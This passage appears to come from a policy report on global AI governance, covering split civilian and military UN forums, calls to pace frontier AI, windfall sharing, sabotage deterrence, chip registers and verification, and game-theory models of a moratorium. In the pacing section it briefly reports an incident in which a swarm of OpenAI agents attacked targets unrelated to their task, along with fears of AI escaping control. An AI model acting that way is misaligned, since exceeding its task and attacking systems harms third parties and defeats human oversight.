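The later figure for A Coruña comes from the list in the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The list includes three nuclear powers, Britain, France and Pakistan, but not India, Israel or Russia. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that tension between the United States and its European allies made some governments reluctant to sign anything jointly, and that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each may prefer shared limits but fears accepting them alone.

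The A Coruña text was already cautious. An expert commission set up through the REAIM process had made five main recommendations, but according to RSIS the text took up only the two on following ethics and international law and keeping humans responsible for military AI. It left out a permanent forum for talks, a network of experts and a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons.

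The United States also launched its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, at the Hague summit. States that endorse it agree, among other things, to conduct legal reviews of new weapons, test military AI throughout its life cycle and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and Russia have not endorsed it. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed this before it opened the declaration to other states in November 2023.

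The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly. Their 2024 resolution has the opposite scope to the one on the scientific panel. It covers military AI from "pre-design" to "sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning", as quoted in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain*. In the UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications*, states added that it "does not cover artificial intelligence in the civilian domain". A second resolution, in 2025, called for three days of informal talks in Geneva in June 2026.

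### What the division does

The two UN mandates work well together for products that are either civilian or military from the start, but general-purpose models are neither. For example, a model might learn during training to give confident answers when its data are out of date. The model is a civilian product at that stage, so the fault is outside the military resolution. If an army later relies on one of those answers, the resulting harm is outside the scientific panel's mandate. The panel may study the fault in a chatbot, and diplomats in the military talks can read its report, but no international forum is responsible for tracing the fault from the company's training run to the battlefield.

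The UN Security Council does not have this restriction because it deals with threats to international security from any source. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) describes a high-level meeting in September at which Sam Altman and Dario Amodei told Council members about the dangers of frontier models. But the United States and China, which lead in AI, both have a veto on the Council.

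Having so many forums also lets governments choose the least demanding one, which scholars call forum shopping. In November 2026, Russia won a vote in New York on an AI governance resolution, days after resisting a stronger mandate on autonomous weapons in Geneva. Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that Russia drafted the resolution, with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors, and that the text leaves out military uses. Russia could thus support international cooperation on AI without accepting any limit on its weapons.

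The UN General Assembly's Second Committee approved a draft on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The United States and the EU objected, and much of the dispute was about how large a role the UN should have in talks on AI (EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026)). Western governments have more influence in the G7 and the OECD, which gives them reason to prefer those forums.

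The UN panel and the *International AI Safety Report* review much of the same research for many of the same governments, and Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist, co-chairs the panel and leads the report. The panel's political standing may justify the repetition. The General Assembly appointed its members, so governments that distrust the report as a British initiative may accept the panel's findings. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), by a former negotiator for developing countries, argues that such panels need both this political legitimacy and freedom from political influence.

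The division between civilian and military forums is hardest on small states. In 2026 a government that wanted a say on both civilian and military AI had to follow summits in A Coruña and New Delhi, the CCW experts' meetings, the June talks on military AI, the Global Dialogue, two committees of the General Assembly and the November conference in Geneva. The United States can send a different team to each, but a foreign ministry with one diplomat working on technology has to skip most of them. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. Some of those initiatives were closed to them, so their absence reflects exclusion as well as a shortage of staff.

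Governments agree on many principles, and have repeatedly endorsed human responsibility, testing and respect for international law in slightly different words. Apart from the Council of Europe, which produced a convention, none of the forums in the table has produced a binding text specifically on AI, and none has set a test that a model must pass or a deadline for action. A government can therefore sign several of the non-binding texts without changing what it does.

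### The case for many bodies

Political scientists have studied this situation in other fields. In 2004, Kal Raustiala and David Victor introduced the term "regime complex" for a set of overlapping bodies that govern one subject with no hierarchy among them. Their example was plant genes, where a single seed could fall under patent rules, a biodiversity treaty and an agreement on food crops, and no authority decided which took precedence.

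Civilian AI governance is now a regime complex of overlapping bodies, since the UN, the OECD, the G7 and the AI summits all cover the same chatbot. The mandates of civilian and military forums, however, exclude each other, so the usual advice on regime complexes, to coordinate bodies that do the same work, would help less there.

In a 2011 article on climate change, Robert Keohane and David Victor argued that when governments' interests differ widely, a loose set of bodies, known as a regime complex, can adapt better than one comprehensive treaty. Governments can move ahead on one subject while they are stuck on another, and can drop an approach that fails without losing everything else.

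The record on AI partly supports the case for having several forums. The G7 agreed on its code for AI developers in about five months in 2023, much faster than the parties to the CCW have moved on autonomous weapons. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 companies, including one from China, promised to publish safety frameworks. Many did, and some of the frameworks have affected what companies do, as OpenAI's pause in 2026 shows. A world body that needed everyone's consent would probably have taken much longer to get the same promise. Having several forums also lets governments get around a veto, as they did with landmines and the arms trade.

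Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared centralised and fragmented governance in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). They argued that a single organisation would have more political weight and would spare governments the expense of attending many meetings. But it could be slow to set up and change, a serious fault when the technology changes every few months. It would also face a trade-off between strict rules and wide membership, because strict rules drive states away.

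They thought other effects would depend on the details. A central body might stop governments from shopping for lenient forums, but shopping can be useful when the first forum is stuck. They mainly warned that a badly designed central body could be worse than fragmentation, because it would be hard to replace. They expected fragmentation to last for the time being and advised observers to watch whether the separate bodies began to organise themselves.

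Civilian bodies have begun to divide the work of AI governance, with the OECD collecting reports for the G7. EJIL: Talk! describes the Global Dialogue as a place to compare different countries' rules and perhaps make them compatible. On the military side, the Netherlands and South Korea carried ideas from the REAIM summits on military AI into the UN General Assembly. Civilian and military forums hardly coordinate with each other. South Korea helped start the REAIM summits and will co-chair the Global Dialogue, but the Dialogue's mandate prevents South Korean diplomats from linking civilian and military AI there.

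In a later article, *Global AI governance* (2024), Huw Roberts, Emmie Hine, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi accept that a new central institution could be valuable but doubt that governments will create one with real power, because governments compete too hard with one another and existing international institutions already work badly. Roberts and colleagues therefore recommend strengthening existing bodies and coordinating them better. This is realistic for civilian AI, but better coordination among civilian bodies would not let any of them discuss the army's version of a model.

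### Whether fragmentation causes weak restraint

The CCW discusses autonomous weapons and includes all the major military powers, yet in November its members agreed "to more talks but no firm commitment", according to the Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This suggests that the number of forums is not the main problem.

The REAIM summits lost the support of China and then the United States, even though their format barely changed between 2023 and 2026 and their texts never became binding. Some observers blamed the parallel talks at the UN. RSIS rejects this explanation because both processes had the same two sponsor countries. It instead blames worsening relations among the major powers and a loss of momentum after Spain held its summit later than planned.

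Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. Several nuclear powers have said publicly that humans must decide whether to use them. Yet according to RSIS, every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN General Assembly resolution on the risks of combining AI with nuclear weapons. These states had a forum, and most did not dispute the basic principle, but they did not want other states to hold them to it.

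This evidence suggests that restraint is weak mainly because governments are unwilling to accept limits, and that fragmentation is largely a result of that unwillingness. EU members share it with the United States, Russia and China. They accepted the world's most detailed AI law for their companies but insisted on exempting their own armed forces.

Fragmentation may still make the problem worse. Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs argued in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007) that powerful states benefit from having many narrow agreements and may create them deliberately. Weaker states then find it harder to form coalitions across subjects, and a powerful state that dislikes a result can move to another forum. The United States could decline the A Coruña text and still point to its own declaration. Refusing would have been more embarrassing if there had been only one text to sign. It is hard to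 say how much difference embarrassment makes, since Russia tolerated a good deal of it in Geneva.

Merging civilian and military talks now would probably do more harm than good. Governments created the UN panel by consensus after agreeing that it would not cover armed forces, and some would probably have blocked it otherwise. In a merged forum, a government wanting to protect its weapons programme would have a reason to obstruct rules on chatbots too.

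If the United States and China ever decided to limit military AI, the division between forums would hardly stop them. They already discuss AI directly, and no UN mandate restricts those talks to civilian uses. The division matters more to the other 191 UN members, which have to work through existing forums.

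## Ways to slow a race and check compliance

The United States and China could agree to slow AI development without a UN forum, and so could the few leading companies. Some proposals would limit the pace of development directly. Others would shrink the reward for winning, reduce suspicion between rivals or threaten any state that tries to get far ahead. Most depend on checking what competitors are doing.

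### The call to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, while competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on the technical methods and rules needed to slow such research deliberately. They did not ask any company to slow down now.

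Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow down. Since about the summer, he wrote, AI had advanced much faster because models were helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

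1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. That depends on how much safety researchers can learn in that time. In Gan's model, a common rule that allowed at most a year's delay still left the chance of catastrophe near one in two.

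*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said he hoped for voluntary slowdowns "until shared safety bars are established", as quoted in *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026). But a company gives up little by endorsing a slower pace until a rule requires one, and the White House accord that the companies signed 17 days later did not limit the pace of development.

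In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei proposed slowing it. A slowdown could preserve Anthropic's lead. This is a good reason to have someone other than Anthropic write the rules, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is unnecessary.

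In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. Such a limit would be hard to write. Existing laws identify powerful models by the computing used to train them, but that measure would miss a company that sped up its research by running thousands of copies of a finished model as researchers. Someone inside the company would have to see how much of the research AI was doing, which is one reason Amodei's plan starts with evaluators.

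In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose a slowdown that starts only when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. The model's developer then pauses some of its work and notifies the other developers, who pause similar work. They resume once adequate safeguards are in place. This would address Ding's concern that a warning makes rivals speed up, because the rivals would have agreed in advance to pause.

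Such an agreement could break competition law. US antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, although the engineers argued that price competition would endanger public safety. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Congress could order a delay, or the government could use the Defense Production Act, which can protect competitors from antitrust claims when they cooperate under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Officials would then have to stop companies from using their meetings to fix prices or keep out newcomers. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics warn intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits.

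Slowing down only in democracies would also help developers elsewhere. Amodei argues that pacing need not sacrifice the American lead, but he wants to keep export controls on chips. Without them, each month of American delay could bring Chinese developers up to a month closer. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, the Toda Peace Institute's response to an earlier essay by Amodei, argues that rules designed to exclude other countries lose legitimacy, and calls for a UN General Assembly process on verification. That process would have more support, but the talks on autonomous weapons suggest it would be slow. A coalition of democracies could probably act sooner because most frontier companies are American, but it would use up a lead it could not replace.

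### Sharing the prize

A company has less reason to hurry if it also benefits when a rival wins. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed a windfall clause, in which companies promise to give away part of any profits that are extraordinarily large relative to the world economy. Even one per cent of world output is more than $1 trillion a year, so companies can make the promise long before they have to pay anything.

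Armstrong's model suggests that who gets the money affects the risk of disaster. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and the risk is 70%. If the winner must instead give the loser 30% of the prize and the leader's safety level is s, the follower expects 0.3s if it lets the leader win and about 0.7(s − 0.3) if it cuts its own safety to overtake. These are equal at s = 0.525, so the leader can choose that level without giving the follower a reason to overtake, and the risk falls to 47.5%.

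If the 30% goes to a charity that neither company cares about, the follower again gets nothing if it loses. It will undercut any leader with a safety level above 0.3, so the risk stays at 70%. The result is better if companies care about the cause, or if a smaller prize makes them less eager to take risks. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that companies would benefit from joining in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous.

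The promise also has to remain in force until there is a windfall. In 2019, OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with any excess going to its nonprofit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. A law or an enforceable contract with rivals would be harder to abandon.

Windfall sharing is less suitable for states than for companies. The United States could promise China cheap access to new medicines, but it is very unlikely to share a cyberweapon. If China mainly fears military defeat, it will value the medicines but still want to win the race.

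### Hotlines and narrow promises

Rivals can reduce the risk of misunderstanding without slowing down. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly messages travelled between them. In 1988 they agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching long-range ballistic missiles, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. For AI, rivals might similarly give each other advance notice of military exercises with autonomous drones.

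When the United States and China agreed on their channel for AI incidents, they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Such channels help only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

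The Washington think tank IFP recommends using the talks with China to prepare verification measures and write joint guidelines for managing rapid AI progress. Engineers from both countries could test equipment for inspecting data centres before their governments agree on any limit. Otherwise, the governments might sign a treaty before anyone knows how to enforce it.

The most specific promise so far came in Lima on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding, but like the commitment that the three powers discussed before the Shenzhen summit, it needs little checking.

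The promise does not cover the information that leaders receive. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. People controlled the decision, but a less sceptical officer might have passed on the false warning. AI could make such errors more persuasive, so a fuller agreement would also set standards for warning systems.

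### The threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes using the threat of sabotage to deter states from seeking dominance through superintelligence. If one state seems close to succeeding, its rivals have reason to stop it. They could recruit insiders to damage the project, attack its computers or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it largely exists already, and want states to make it more stable by explaining how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

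Critics point out that a nuclear power can retaliate after an attack, but sabotage has to come before the rival finishes. Governments would therefore need to know how close the rival was, although AI capabilities are hard to count or measure. Waiting too long would make the threat useless, while acting too early may start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

Sabotage may also achieve little. Destroying a data centre does not destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere or researchers' knowledge. A state that expected an attack could spread its work over many sites or move it underground, making it even harder for rivals to monitor.

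Supporters can reply that governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, so it is safer to discuss the limits beforehand. That is a fair argument for crisis planning. But how well the threat of sabotage slows development depends on the quality of a state's intelligence, and states with good enough intelligence could probably use it to verify an agreement instead.

### How inspectors could check AI development

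Verification could start with an international register of advanced AI chips, which does not yet exist. Because so few factories make these chips, the register could track each one by serial number from manufacture to disposal. Manufacturers know their first customers, and export licences cover some sales, but chips then pass through resellers. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one place, they could do four training runs of 10²⁶ calculations each, all at once, in about 90 days.

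Timing a chip's replies can help to prove where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded request and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 4 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than 600 km away. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. The method also requires the owner to keep the chip connected, and inspectors have to trust that the code identifying the chip is still inside it.

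Governments could also require owners to report large data centres. A US executive order issued in October 2023 required companies to report computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ calculations a second, roughly the capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but President Trump cancelled it in January 2025. The EU requires developers to notify the European Commission of models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Rival states do not exchange such reports.

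Satellites can help check the reports by spotting large sites. An H100 chip with its share of servers and cooling uses perhaps 1.4 kilowatts, so a site with 32,000 of them needs about 45 megawatts, with power lines and cooling equipment large enough to support that load. A site with 1,000 needs 1.4 megawatts, little enough to hide in an ordinary office or factory.

On-site inspectors could test a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose the owner has secretly replaced 1% of the chips with dummies. If inspectors test 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that they find no dummy is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This probability hardly depends on the size of the site. Inspectors already use random sampling in other industries, and it requires no new technology. However, no government has given a rival the right to enter its data centres.

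It is much harder to find out what the chips have been computing. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a method that resembles a financial audit:

1. During training, the chips regularly record a hash of the model's weights. A hash is a short code that changes completely if even one weight changes, but does not reveal the weights.
2. The developer keeps its training data, its code and saved versions of the model.
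3. An inspector later picks some stretches of the training at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust, kept at the developer's site, checks the saved versions against the hashes and repeats the chosen stretches.
5. The inspector learns only whether the results agree with the developer's account.

If the training is divided into 1,000 stretches and the inspector repeats 30 at random, the check takes about 3% of the original computing. A developer that lied about 100 stretches would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of escaping detection. The records also have to account for all the chips' time, since a developer could otherwise train a second model at night and report only the first.

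Researchers have tested parts of this method, but nobody has used it between hostile states. Repeating a calculation can give a slightly different result, because chips may add numbers in a different order. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a cheat might exploit. The two sides would also have to build a computer that neither could secretly alter. Some commercial chips can already certify what software they are running, but in 2025 researchers broke comparable protections with equipment that cost less than $1,000. The attack relied on physical access to the machine, which any government would have in its own data centre.

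### Secret military facilities

No government is likely to let a rival's inspectors wander around a military computing centre.

| Check | What works today | What is only designed | How a secret military site gets around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales records and export licences | A register of every advanced chip | Buying through front companies or from domestic factories |
| Reporting data centres | National reporting rules for some models | Exchange of reports between rivals | The government leaves the site out |
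| Inspecting sites | Satellite images, and evaluators whom companies invite | International inspectors with a right of entry | The government refuses entry |
| Confirming a training run | Company records that evaluators can read | Tamper-resistant records and repeated calculations | Nobody outside sees the records |

*Methods of checking AI development and their limits.*

A complete chip register would indirectly reveal some secret sites, because the other side could tell that chips were missing, though not where they were. If factories have shipped 2 million chips, owners have scrapped 100,000 and inspectors can find 1.84 million, then 60,000 are missing. If those are H100s, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ calculations in about 48 days. But the register would have to begin with an estimate of the chips already in use. If 5 million were in use and the estimate was wrong by 3%,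 the error would be 150,000 chips, enough to hide the missing 60,000.

Negotiators could allow each armed force a fixed number of chips that inspectors never see. If the allowance were too small to train a frontier model, the other side could tolerate some secrecy, and armed forces could still run finished models. This would limit development without revealing how either side uses AI in war, but the allowance would have to shrink as training methods improved. Agreement with China would also be hard to reach because it makes some of its own chips and would have to open those factories to inspectors.

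Inspectors could also focus on people, since a secret project needs skilled researchers, and a treaty could protect those who report violations. Whistleblowers have exposed secret weapons programmes before, but fewer would come forward in states that punish dissent severely, so the measure would restrain open societies more.

### When states would choose a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to model when two rival states would stop racing to superintelligence out of self-interest. Each state chooses once, either to pause and take full precautions or to race. Racing is faster, but if a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance that its AI escapes control and ruins both states.

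A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the winner's advantage. At W = 1, the loser gets nothing. A catastrophe costs each state C, which may be greater than 1. The front-runner's lead is Δ, and σ measures uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence. If both states make the same choice, the front-runner wins with this probability:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

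A state that races while the other pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 4.5 when σ = 0.1.

In an example where the states are level (Δ = 0), W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 2, each state has an even chance of the prize if both pause, for an expected value of 0.50. A state that races alone wins 82% of the time, and its expected value is 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 2), or 0.45.

| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
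|---|---|---|
| The state pauses | 0.50 | −0.06 |
| The state races | 0.45 | 0.13 |

*A state's expected payoff, calculated from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues.*

Whatever its rival does, a state does better by racing if C is below 1.59 and by pausing if C is above 8.86. Between those values, each state does best by copying the other, so both a joint pause and a race can last, and which one results depends on trust.

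By the same figures, the more governments fear a catastrophe, the less reliable verification has to be. At C = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival will too, but at C = 5, 20% is enough.

When one state is ahead, the state behind is the one that has to be persuaded to pause. With a lead of Δ = 0.2, the front-runner wins 88% of the time if both states make the same choice. At C = 2, it pauses even if the other state races, because it still has a 62% chance of winning. The state behind races, because that raises its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21. It pauses only if C is above 3.56. Both states then pause without needing to trust each other, whereas evenly matched states would need a C of 8.86 to do the same.

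Uncertainty makes restraint easier because extra speed is less likely to decide the race. When the states are level, raising uncertainty (σ) from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the two thresholds from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.76 and 2.16. A smaller prize (W) also makes restraint easier, so an offer to share the benefits of AI could make a moratorium more attractive. With W at 0.7 and σ at 0.1, the thresholds are 0.81 and 5.91.

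C = 2 means that the step from a safe defeat to a catastrophe is twice as bad as the step from victory to defeat. Anyone who thinks human extinction is vastly worse than losing to a rival would choose a much higher number, which would make the moratorium easy. Officials who see defeat as nearly as bad as extinction would choose a lower one. They may also think 15% is an overestimate of the risk from racing. At 5%, the lower threshold for level rivals would rise from 1.59 to 2.93, although racing would also bring less speed in the model.

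Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is growing, citing surveys, open letters and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Two of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence. Much of their evidence about governments dates from 2023 and 2024, before the Trump administration changed American policy.

The model's moratorium is also more attractive than a real one might be. When both states pause, one of them still wins the whole prize without any risk, which is closer to a slow, safe race than to a ban. If a moratorium lasted for decades and nobody got superintelligence, each state would gain less than the model assumes, and the temptation to leave would probably grow as the technology became cheaper. The model can't capture that growth because its states choose only once.

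### Measures that need no treaty

Governments can make AI safer at home without waiting for their rivals. A defence ministry could refuse to buy any model that an independent evaluator has not tested, and require suppliers to report updates and serious failures. Every bidder would have to meet the same standard, so a company would not lose the contract for being careful. Antitrust law would not be an obstacle, because the buyer sets the terms. Since November 2025 the Pentagon has been phasing in a similar programme for cybersecurity, which requires many contractors to prove they protect sensitive information, in some cases through an outside assessment.

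Procurement standards are weak when the buyer is also in a hurry. Hegseth used the Pentagon's purchasing power to remove limits on AI, and a defence secretary could waive a safety standard just as easily. Congress could make a standard harder to waive by writing it into law. It would also need to pay for small suppliers' testing, or the standard could leave the military dependent on a few large suppliers.

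Before using a model in operations, armed forces could have it tested by people who do not answer to the commanders who want it. Such tests need not take years, but detecting rare errors requires many trials. If a targeting system makes no mistakes in 300 realistic trials, testers can be about 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a mistake. These results apply only to the version and conditions tested, so a major update or a new battlefield would require further trials. Testers could run many trials automatically on recorded data, but they would need live exercises to see whether tired staff notice a bad recommendation.

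A national law could bind every company in a country at once. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that California and New York already require frontier developers to publish safety information, and it proposes a federal law requiring regular risk reports and at least one independent evaluator. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on 2 June 2026, alongside a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act and a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The companies' support makes a law more likely, but lawmakers should expect them to prefer requirements they already meet.

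Outside evaluators and published reports would not necessarily slow anyone down. A law limiting the speed of AI development would, but it would also give the government great power over which companies may develop AI and when. Officials could use licences to punish critics, and Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had used the supply-chain designation in this way against Anthropic. Clear criteria, published reasons and quick court appeals would reduce that danger. The law would also have to cover work for the armed forces, or a company could move its fastest research into a classified project.
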